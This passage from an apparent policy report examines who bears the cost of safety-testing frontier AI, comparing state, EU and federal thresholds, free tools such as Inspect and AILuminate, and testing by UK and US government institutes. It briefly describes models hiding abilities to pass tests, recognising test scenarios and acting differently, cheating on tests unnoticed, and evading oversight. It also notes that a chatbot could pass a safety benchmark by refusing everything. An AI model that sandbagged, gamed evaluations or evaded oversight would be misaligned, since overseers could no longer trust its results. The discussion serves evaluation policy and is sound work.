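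Anthropic would have to comply with the rules it proposes, so its choice of thresholds deserves some suspicion. A year earlier, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company gave $100 million in revenue as an example threshold and asked start-ups for their views. Raising the threshold to $500 million would exempt more of Anthropic's smaller rivals but not Anthropic, which earns far more than either figure. That counts against the idea that the company designed its proposal to burden newcomers.

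| Rule or proposal | Who owes the full duties | Main duties | What smaller developers owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments; report incidents within 15 days | If over 10^26: short model report and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, but incidents within 72 hours; pay a share of the regulator's costs | If over 10^26: short model report and incident reports |
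| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | If over 10^26: short model report and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Over 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | If over 10^25: the same legal duties, with simpler compliance under the code of practice |
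| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; hire licensed auditors | Report on each new frontier model; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, in committee | Over 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending | Risk framework, incident reports and independent audits, scaled to the developer's size | Lighter duties for smaller frontier developers |
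| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 operations and either $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Test for four risks; report every six months; engage an independent evaluator; maintain security | Nothing |

### The European Union's computing threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the company's revenue. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, and can argue that its model should not be in the category. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing.

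At the processor price assumed above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a start-up can raise from investors before it sells anything. If The Future Society's 2023 estimate of about €824,000 for testing and paperwork is roughly right, compliance would add 6 or 7% to that computing bill, which such a company could afford. A start-up that had to build its own test team would pay far more. The two hypothetical firms in the previous section each spent $10 million a year on testing, which would be half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales.

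The EU deals with small firms mainly by adjusting how they comply. Developers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet the law. The code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", the EU's term for somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 staff. These signatories can put less detail in the report they file on each model, in keeping with their size and capacity. They can also ask the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, for support or resources.

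The reporting concession saves staff time but does not reduce the cost of testing. The offer of help could save more, since it might include test materials or expert advice. But the code does not entitle a small firm to any fixed amount of either, so a start-up can't count on that help when it plans its budget.

Another provision may help a developer behind the frontier more, because it waives the code's requirement for independent external evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. This resembles the relative assessment that the Frontier Model Forum recommends. But the developer must know enough about the older model to make the comparison, which is easy with its own model and hard with that of a competitor that keeps the details secret.

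California requires developers to publish their reports, whereas the EU has them disclose directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Keeping most European filings out of public view protects a small firm's trade secrets, but it also prevents other small firms from learning from the results.

### Exemption as a rival to public funding

The second premise of the entry-barrier objection, that a legal duty to test falls on newcomers as well as established firms, is mostly false for American law. None of the three state laws requires a developer with less than $500 million in revenue to run a frontier test, and the proposals with lower revenue thresholds cover only developers that also spend very large sums on AI. SB 53's thresholds achieve one of the legislature's stated aims, "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

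Unlike public funding, exemption costs taxpayers nothing and doesn't have to wait for an agency to hire scarce testers. It also spares small developers the legal and paperwork costs that free tests would leave in place. If the only goal were to protect small developers from the cost of required tests, exemption would be the better policy. It works less well when a firm grows, when a small firm's model becomes dangerous, or when someone other than the legislature asks for tests.

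### The jump at the threshold

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan compares audits and required evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the frontier developers. OpenAI promised in the proposal to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups but did not define the framework's threshold. Khan concludes that the promise depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance.

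With a $500 million revenue threshold, the cost of testing looks bearable. Suppose a firm's full testing programme costs $10 million a year, as in the earlier example. A firm with revenue of $499 million owes none of it, and an extra $2 million contract could make it liable for the whole amount. That gives the firm a perverse incentive to stay below the threshold, but the cost is 2% of revenue, or 5% with the $15 million for safeguards. If the firm's revenue doubles the next year, both percentages halve. Most firms of that size would already do some testing, so their costs would rise by less than the full amount.

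The state laws also delay the full duties for a firm that outgrows the exemption, because they measure revenue over the previous calendar year. A firm that passes $500 million in March doesn't face the full duties until January, and Illinois allows another 90 days before the audit requirement begins. The revenue of affiliates under common control counts too, so a firm can't avoid the threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries, and a small laboratory loses its exemption if a large company buys it.

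How large a testing bill looks under the FRONTIER Act depends heavily on whether a firm's size is measured by revenue or by AI spending. If the Act's figures are totals for 36 months, a firm just over both thresholds would average about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending. A $10 million testing programme would equal 60% of its revenue but add only 3% to its spending. Spending is the better guide here, because a company whose investors will fund AI development at 20 times its sales is not going to give up over a 3% increase, although it will have less to spend on competing with larger firms.

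New York and Illinois also impose a smaller charge on large developers, a pro rata share of what each state spends administering its law. Neither statute specifies whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue. If ten developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a firm just above the threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Shares based on revenue would remove that difference.

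Legislators can reduce the jump in duties without spending public money by adding them in stages, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to do. For example, a company new to the large category could publish a framework in its first year and hire an auditor in its second.

### When small firms can build dangerous models

Exempting small developers is safe only as long as they can't build models that pose catastrophic risks. SB 53's findings state that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. Anthropic's framework also warns that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

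The speed of that fall determines how long a computing threshold lasts. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in just over two years and about 10^24 in just over four. At today's processor price, the training run would then cost $1.4 million instead of $140 million. A small company could train the model without having to produce even the short report California requires, and the model would also be well below the EU's threshold.

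The rules differ in how quickly officials can update them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic proposes at least an annual review by a government agency. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds by rule. Raising them would release more firms from the duties, but addressing the danger from cheaper models would mean lowering or replacing them.

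Thresholds could instead be based on what a model can do, which Anthropic suggests may make sense over time. A capability threshold would exempt harmless models even if they were expensive to train, and cover dangerous ones even if their developers were small. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the model is above the threshold, whereas it can count its computing operations or sales without any testing. Every developer near the threshold would therefore again bear some of the cost that the exemption had removed.

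California requires its Department of Technology to aim for definitions that developers can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Computing and revenue thresholds meet all three criteria fairly well. A capability threshold fails at least the first, because developers can't test a model before training it.

### Tests that the law does not require

Even if every statute exempts a small developer, it may have to test its model because customers or investors ask it to. A bank or hospital choosing between suppliers can read the large developers' published risk assessments and, from 2028, the redacted audit reports that Illinois requires. It may then ask a small supplier for something similar. Investors may also ask, since a serious accident could destroy the company they own. It is unclear how often customers or investors do this, and there are no good figures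 on what meeting their requests costs small developers.

Perault of Andreessen Horowitz prefers that customers judge safety from many competing benchmarks. That arrangement would rely on this pressure. A start-up would still need results to show its customers, and some customers might want tests that cost more than a simple benchmark.

OpenAI's proposal includes what Khan calls a "procurement gate", a condition on government purchasing that relies on evaluation methods and assessors that do not yet exist. A small developer might be free to release its model but unable to sell it to a federal agency. Foreign governments could also impose conditions. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been appropriately safety-tested before they allow its deployment.

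Officials can also restrict frontier AI developers under laws that weren't written for frontier AI. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the White House used existing export control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone. A revenue exemption in a testing law would not protect a small firm from such an order. Credible test results might help the firm argue against it, if the firm could afford the testing.

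### Where public help would make a difference

The case for subsidy is weak near a revenue threshold of $500 million, because a firm of that size can afford to test. Public help in finding competent auditors and evaluators quickly would be more useful, since a newly covered company in Illinois may have only 90 days before the audit requirement starts. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories today, so probably only a few companies would need this help each year. The case for subsidy is much stronger in the EU, where a developer can be covered before it has any revenue.

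Capability thresholds would widen the need for public testing, because many developers would have to find out whether the law covered them. A free screening test could settle most cases. The computing for a repeated set of agent benchmarks costs about $6,400 (see the previous section), so a government could screen a hundred models for about $640,000, plus staff costs. Only developers whose models did well on the screening test would need the expensive testing. Without public screening, a capability threshold could impose costs on the small developers that American law does not now cover.

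Public help could also serve developers that test voluntarily or because a customer asks. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the federal standards agency produce a template for documenting models and would have opened a national pool of computing and data to small companies. It also included a programme of shared AI testbeds, but users of the national laboratories would have had to pay unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the charge. A start-up with no legal duty to test might not test at all if it had to pay.

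## What can free test suites and software do for a small developer?

A start-up with no legal duty to test can already download enough free test suites and software to screen a model for dangerous knowledge and hacking skill in a week or two. But the most realistic tests of biological risk are not available to download, and the start-up still needs people who know how to draw out a model's full ability and judge what a score means. The free tests also become less useful over time, because anyone can train a model on published questions.

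### Tools to download

The UK's AISI released Inspect, a program for testing language models, in May 2024. UK AISI's *Inspect* explains that each test has three parts. A dataset holds the questions, with correct answers or grading guidance. A "solver" puts each question to the model, using tools or several rounds of prompting if necessary. A "scorer" marks the output. A developer can replace one part and keep the rest. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the testing group Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own software because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. A small developer starting from nothing would presumably save at least as much work.

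The tests are in a companion collection, Inspect Evals, which AISI founded with the research groups Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It held more than 120 evaluations by May 2026. Most measure coding, mathematics, general knowledge and the like, but the catalogue, UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, also lists tests that bear on severe risks:

- the 3,668 multiple-choice questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark;
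- 40 professional-level hacking challenges from security competitions, and a separate set of 40 known flaws in real web applications for a model to exploit;
- ten Google DeepMind tasks on self-proliferation, such as installing a model or operating a digital wallet, which a model might need to do to keep itself running outside its developer's control;
- tests of whether a model can reason about human oversight and get around it;
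- 500 prompts in which experts try to extract help with threats to national security and public safety.

The collection lets a small developer watch its model attempt real tasks related to cyberattacks and loss of control. For biology it has only questions, which test what the model knows but not whether that knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory.

A good workstation can run the test software, but the developer also needs processors to run the model itself. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 gigabytes of disk space. Most of its tests run in half a gigabyte of memory, though a few need 32 gigabytes.

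Other governments' free tools mostly address different problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, offers Dioptra, a platform that developers install on their own machines to run and record experiments. NIST said Dioptra could help "small to medium-sized businesses" check AI developers' claims, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*. The main example on NIST's *Motivation* page, which explains why it built Dioptra, is attacks on predictive models, such as altered images that fool a classifier. Dioptra could help a small laboratory keep good records, but the laboratory would need its own tests for severe risks.

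Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives away two tools. The AI Verify toolkit tests models that classify or predict from tables and images, according to Resaro, a partner firm. The other, Moonshot, runs benchmarks and automated attacks on language models and has a web interface for people who prefer not to write code. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks in the test guidance that Moonshot follows: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A bank about to install a chatbot has good reason to check all four, but only the last has much bearing on severe risks, because it concerns how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards.

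### Tests that a host runs

Two other programmes keep their test questions secret and run the tests themselves. NIST launched one of them, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Any person or organisation that accepts the rules can submit a model, and NIST (2026) promises to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. The programme began with results from one example model and will take only "a very limited number" more in its first phase.

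A small developer would learn nothing about severe risks from AITE's current tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variants in human genomes, and spotting emergencies in images. NIST also posts every submitted system's results with the submitter's name, which might put off a start-up that expects a poor score. But NIST eventually wants to run hundreds of tests, and the arrangement would suit severe-risk tests well.

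The other hosted test, AILuminate, comes from MLCommons, a non-profit industry body that relies on sponsors and working groups with members from companies and universities. Its official version sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts in each language, spread over 12 categories of harm, and a grading model marks the replies. The grade depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference system based on some of the safest small open models, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. If the reference system gives 120 harmful replies, a chatbot that gives between 60 and 180 earns "Good", and one with more than 360 earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 harmful replies.

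AILuminate measures how often a chatbot responds unsafely to a single crude or moderately deceptive prompt. It does not measure how much the chatbot could help a determined attacker, and MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could pass by refusing to give any useful answers.

| Tool | Who pays | Cost to the developer | Severe risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK government | Free | Depends on the tests the user adds |
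| Inspect Evals | UK government and donors | Free | Biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, self-proliferation, evading oversight |
| Dioptra | US government | Free | None without the user's own tests |
| AITE | US government | No fee listed | None yet |
| AILuminate | MLCommons' sponsors | Free demo; official test on enquiry, no price listed | Harmful replies, but not dangerous abilities |
| AI Verify toolkit and Moonshot | Foundation owned by Singapore's government | Free | Resistance to adversarial prompts (Moonshot only) |

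There is little evidence that small developers use any of these tools. The Inspect users that AISI names are Apollo, METR and other governments. Singapore's guidance draws on tests by more than 30 companies, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), but those companies tested applications built on language models. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 benchmarked models. For the first release, MLCommons chose the vendors of greatest public interest and offered its sponsors a place in the results. A small laboratory can download Inspect without telling anyone, so more small developers may use it than these lists show. Nobody has shown how much the free tools have saved small developers.

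### Testing one model with ten people

A ten-person laboratory that modifies an open-weight model may want to know whether the result is dangerous. One engineer can install Inspect and the collection, then connect them to the laboratory's copy of the model. The question sets run quickly. The hacking and self-proliferation tasks take longer because the model needs a sealed environment to run code in. The cost of computing is unlikely to be the obstacle, given the earlier estimate of about $6,400 for a repeated set of agent benchmarks.

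The laboratory is responsible for the sealed environment. Inspect includes tools for building one, and AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, explains how to match the containment to the risk. The Playbook also covers the machines, records and cost controls that a serious testing team needs. AISI says most teams have had to develop these from scratch. The guidance is good, but the laboratory still has to supply the equipment and someone to watch it.

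The first scores will probably be too low, because nobody has yet worked on elicitation. A test's default compute limit can lower them further, as UK AISI has found.

Because the laboratory has the model's parameters, it can train a version that rarely refuses, whereas an outside tester such as UK AISI has to ask companies for one. But the laboratory probably lacks someone who has done this work before. A beginner can also inflate the score by refining prompts on the same tasks that produce it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how to guard against this by keeping separate tasks for refining prompts and for final scoring.

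Someone then has to interpret the result. Suppose the model solves 12 of the 40 hacking challenges, or 30%. If those challenges were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. Luck could explain the gap between this model and an older one that solved 8. On the 3,668 knowledge questions, the margin of error is less than two percentage points. The laboratory therefore has only a rough estimate of what its model can do, which matters more than the model's knowledge.

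The laboratory also needs to know what score should cause concern, which the software can't determine. For many small developers, a relative assessment, which compares the new model with an older, safe one, would be enough, provided that someone has published the older model's results on the same version of the test.

Free tools help a small developer least when a high score suggests that its model may be dangerous. AISI's 2024 paper warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and described three tiers of testing. The automated tier takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and the free tools cover much of it. A worrying result leads to a second tier, with elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards and some probing by experts. The third tier takes several weeks and can include a human uplift study. The free tools don't provide the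 ten-person laboratory with experts or study participants. It also can't obtain tests that use classified information, or those that the European Commission is keeping private for enforcement.

### Free tests need paid maintainers

Someone also has to keep the free tests working. Volunteers have written much of the code in Inspect Evals. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers who rebuild tests from published papers under one manager. Research code is often poor, and the researchers who wrote it rarely expected anyone to use it to decide whether a model was safe to release.

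In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the collection under contract to AISI, appealed for $50,000 to keep it going. It had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. That gave it about two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports within three days. Private donors provided the $50,000.

Arcadia's appeal also describes faults reported by users, including staff at AISI and CAISI. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently because the tools were badly configured or because the model had cheated without anyone noticing. An update to a widely used software library stopped some tests from working at all. Users who did not trust a test had to check it themselves, and a national institute can spare an engineer for that work more easily than a ten-person laboratory can.

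In May 2026 the collection's maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests and began listing tests that other people host. UK AISI's *About the Register* explains that thorough checks on every submission had become too much work and had discouraged contributors. Most quality checks on new tests are now meant to inform users, and failing one of these does not keep a test off the list. This will make more tests available, but small developers will have to judge the quality of more of them themselves.

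Better maintenance would be cheap. Arcadia estimated that £90,000 would pay for about three full-time staff for three months, which comes to £360,000 a year. That is roughly a quarter of what Active Site spent on its single laboratory trial, and every developer that uses the collection would benefit. Funding this work would be one of the easiest ways for governments to start helping small developers.

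### Why open tests lose value

Maintainers can fix broken code, but they can't keep published questions secret. Test questions and answers spread across the internet, and developers collect text from the internet to train their models. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, is one of the best-known tests in Inspect Evals. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

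A leak can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 500-question test without having seen the questions, but 100 of them were in its training data with their answers. If it gets those 100 right from memory and solves 40% of the other 400, it scores 260 out of 500, or 52%.

In a test of dangerous knowledge, this kind of error makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a small developer to pay for safeguards it doesn't need. It also makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a new model that has seen the questions will look more capable than an old one that hasn't.

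Deliberate tuning is a greater danger to the public because a developer usually wants its model to look safe. The developer can train the model to refuse the published prompts, or to answer the published questions wrongly, without changing how it handles similar requests. MLCommons warns that a chatbot trained on the organization's public practice prompts will handle those prompts well without becoming equally safe in general. Capability tests are vulnerable too. Weij and colleagues (2024), cited in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, showed that people can prompt or train models to hide particular abilities. Someone who knows the exact questions can hide abilities more narrowly, with less damage to the model's ordinary usefulness.

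A model may also recognise a test without any help from its developer. Published scenarios have familiar features, such as a fictional company about to replace its AI assistant, or a hidden "flag". A model trained on descriptions of such scenarios could behave well in one and differently in real use. Researchers already modify tests from Inspect Evals to study this, according to Arcadia. Recognition matters most in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will resort to blackmail. Recognising a hacking challenge can't give a model the skill to find the flag, though the model could hold back and score lower.

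Even a test that never leaks becomes too easy as models improve, often within months, as METR noted of biology benchmarks. Once the old and new models both score 98%, the test can't show which is more capable. AISI tries to delay this by writing very hard tasks and giving partial credit for intermediate steps, so testers can see progress before any model completes a task. An old, easy test still has some use for a developer far behind the frontier. If the developer's model fails it even after serious elicitation, the model probably can't do harder tasks either.

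### Why some tests stay secret

Secrecy protects a test from leaks and keeps developers from tuning models to it, but the most sensitive tests would be secret even if nobody cheated. AISI says that writing a detailed attack scenario often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them. A good test includes that information in its questions, and its marking guide may include the solutions. For example, a marking guide that explains why a virus experiment failed would help someone troubleshoot their own.

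Cyber tests pose a similar problem. The free test with 40 flaws in web applications can be public because the flaws are already known. A test that uses unpublished flaws is harder to cheat on and closer to what an advanced attacker does, but publishing it would reveal flaws that attackers could still exploit.

Thurnherr and colleagues argue that some tests draw on classified data and therefore need government developers, but they warn against overestimating how many. Developers can build a large share of biological tests without security clearance, such as tests of how well a model gives general guidance on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Governments could therefore share more tests with small developers than a rule keeping all biological tests secret would allow.

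Money would not solve the access problem for the remaining tests. AISI divides its staff into groups with named members, restricts information to those who need it, gives code names to companies and testing exercises, and hires specialists to try to break into its systems. A ten-person laboratory that received a sensitive test would have to protect it to roughly the same standard, which could easily cost more than the test was worth to the laboratory.

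Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Users of Inspect Evals, which is open, discovered broken tools and unreliable scoring because they could run the code and read it. A small developer that gets a bad result from a secret test can't check the test this way. MLCommons, for example, won't show developers which prompts their chatbot failed on the official test, although it invites them to get in touch if the grade differs greatly from their practice result.

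### Hidden tests, fresh questions and graded access

Test results are most trustworthy when the host keeps the prompts hidden, and AILuminate combines a hidden test with a public practice set. MLCommons wrote the two sets of prompts to be equally hard, so a system that wasn't trained on the practice set should score about the same on both. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to 24 of the 12,000 practice prompts and 240 of the hidden ones, its developer has almost certainly trained it on the practice set, perhaps by accident. This comparison works only while the hidden prompts stay secret. A developer that runs the model on its own computers receives every hidden prompt and could record it, so AISI asks companies to guarantee that they won't log its questions.

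The host can close that gap by running the model on its own machines. A company with a secret model may be reluctant to hand it over, even to NIST, which promises in its *FAQs* to protect submitted models as controlled government information. The developer of an open-weight model loses nothing by handing it over, since anyone can download the model once it is released. Hosted testing therefore suits open-weight developers, who worry most about the cost of testing.

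Replacing test questions regularly works well where new ones are plentiful. The tests listed in UK AISI's *Evals* include LiveCodeBench, which collects fresh problems from programming contests, and EvoEval, which alters old problems so that memorised answers no longer work. Biology has no comparable supply of new questions, and replacing the Virology Capabilities Test annually would cost about $0.4 million a year. Results on new questions also can't be compared directly with old results, so someone has to retest older models before a small developer can compare its own with them. A public body should do this, because no single developer has much reason to pay for it.

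Graded access means giving more sensitive material to fewer people. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the four levels that AILuminate already has. Anyone can download 1,200 demonstration prompts. A developer can ask for the full practice set of 12,000 and run it in-house with an open grading model, or take an online practice test with MLCommons' private grader. Only the official test uses the hidden prompts, and only its results may appear under the MLCommons name. A start-up can therefore practise for little money, but it needs the official test, whose price is unlisted, to show a customer an MLCommons grade.

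The same design would work for severe risks. Knowledge questions and known software flaws could stay open to everyone. A public body could lend harder tasks to developers that pass a background check, and run the most sensitive tests itself without showing anyone the questions. Access to the lent tasks is the hardest part to make fair. A university laboratory with a safety record and an institutional address would pass a check easily, while an open-source group whose members have never met in person might fail it or give up waiting. It would help such a group to go directly from the open tests to the hosted ones, because a host that reveals no questions has little reason to vet the people who submit models.

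That would make the host's capacity the main limit on access. If the host tests models in the order they arrive, a large firm can submit several versions of a model while a small one prepares its only entry. A public host could prevent this by limiting how many models each firm may have in the queue, or by reserving places for developers that can't afford to test elsewhere.

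## What have government institutes tested, and for whom?

Government institutes have mostly tested models from the largest American laboratories and the strongest downloadable Chinese models. The US institute has only 20 to 30 staff, and work for five large companies probably takes up most of its testing time. On a rough estimate, it could screen a hundred small developers' models a year for about $5 million, less than a third of the budget increase the administration has requested for it. But the government has directed the institute to focus on frontier models and foreign rivals, and it is moving towards classified tests and unpublished results, which are much less useful to a small firm.

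### The British and American records

The UK's AISI has been building its testing team since November 2023. In an October 2024 account of its methods, it listed four areas of work: misuse of models for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation of beliefs; models that act on their own in ways that limit human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. By then it had published results for four large language models from major companies and had run several pre-release tests.

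Its American counterpart, CAISI, began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about it use the name CAISI. On 5 May 2026 it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but did not break the total down by developer or risk. An "evaluation" can mean anything from a few days' work on one question to a full assessment.

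The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards, staff from other agencies can take part, and the work can take place in classified facilities. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms. The original agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

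UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to House appropriators for more. Transformer puts CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million, because it can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes CAISI's $10 million as about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

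*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30. The paper is from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that wants CAISI to grow. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people, which would mean at least 60 to 90.

How long a test takes depends on its scope. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished a full assessment about three weeks later, on 8 July. A narrower test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, took a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The testers used a public benchmark of 41 tasks and ten attempts at an existing cyber range. They called the findings preliminary and gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other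 models' scores because the score rested on that one benchmark.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding, 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million, inferred from press comparisons | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Full-time staff | More than three times CAISI's | 20–30 |
| Published count of tests | Results for four models, plus several tests before release (October 2024) | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) |
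| Main risks | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; loss of oversight; social harms; weak safeguards | Cyber, chemical and biological threats; foreign models |
| Access before release | Voluntary, by arrangement with companies | Voluntary agreements with five companies |
| Time per test | One to two weeks for automated tests; several weeks for the deepest | One week for a narrow cyber test; three weeks for a full assessment |

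Other governments have also funded testing. The America First Policy Institute puts total commitments at $39 million for Singapore's institute and $36 million for Canada's, compared with $30 million for CAISI since 2024. The published Singaporean tests described in the previous section covered applications such as chatbots, so they provide little evidence about severe risks. The EU's AI Office is buying tests for enforcement through the €9 million tender described earlier, so a developer is more likely to be tested as part of an inquiry than as a customer.

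### Who gets a test

The institutes choose most of what they test, and they look for the most capable models. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best available. It identified them partly by how much computing developers had used in training, since more computing tends to produce a more capable model. The institute acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose risks. When it later tested downloadable models, it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each might be the most capable downloadable model at hacking.

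This approach is sensible because the institute exists to help the government learn about the frontier. But under it, a small developer's model is tested only if it might be among the best in the world. A university group that has modified an older model may want to know whether the result is dangerous, but the answer matters more to the group than to the government.

The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the US government for voluntary testing, a role that does not exclude small firms. Some of its 40 evaluations may have been for small developers, though NIST named none. The May announcement also gave no procedure for companies to apply. NIST's hosted programme, AITE, is open to anyone but has no severe-risk tests yet.

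The large companies benefit from this arrangement. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. None of the documents lists one found by CAISI. In effect, British taxpayers are paying for expert testing of products from some of the industry's richest firms. The public benefits too, because many people use those products. But a small developer whose model has the same flaw has to find it alone or pay someone to look, so public testing as it now works may slightly widen the gap that the entry-barrier objection describes.

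A small developer that did get a test might find little use for the result. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, so a start-up could not expect a certificate to show its customers. A test may not protect a developer from government restrictions either. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable in June. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

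### The Scale AI agreement

One programme did promise to serve small developers. In February 2025 the American institute signed an agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and supplies data for AI models. The two would design new evaluations together, and Scale would run them. Scale announced that "model builders of all sizes" would be able to test with it voluntarily and, if they wished, share one set of results with safety institutes around the world. The international network of these institutes then had ten members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada.

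The design was close to public evaluation infrastructure. Governments would contribute expertise to the tests, and Scale, a private company, would supply the staff to run them, so governments would not have to build their own testing operations, which Scale called "costly and time-consuming." One set of results for many governments would also have saved a small exporter from repeating the work in each country. The announcement promised efficient access but did not mention a price. If Scale charged the full cost of each test, the agreement would spread the cost of designing tests, but small developers would still have to pay to run them.

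The partnership published its first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, contrary to what Scale's researchers had expected.

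DualChem is useful research and fills a gap. The 2025 announcement had suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, but the government chose chemistry, which can tell a small developer more about severe risks. The benchmark does not clearly fulfil the promise to builders of all sizes, though. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, described it to FedScoop as "another tool" for the government to assess AI risk. Scale is keeping the questions private so that models can't learn them, so a small developer would need Scale or the government to run the test. Fenkell said Scale could "easily" build similar tests in any other field the government cared about, but the work so far has produced one benchmark in 20 months, and covering more fields will be slow unless the pace picks up.

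### Executive Order 14409

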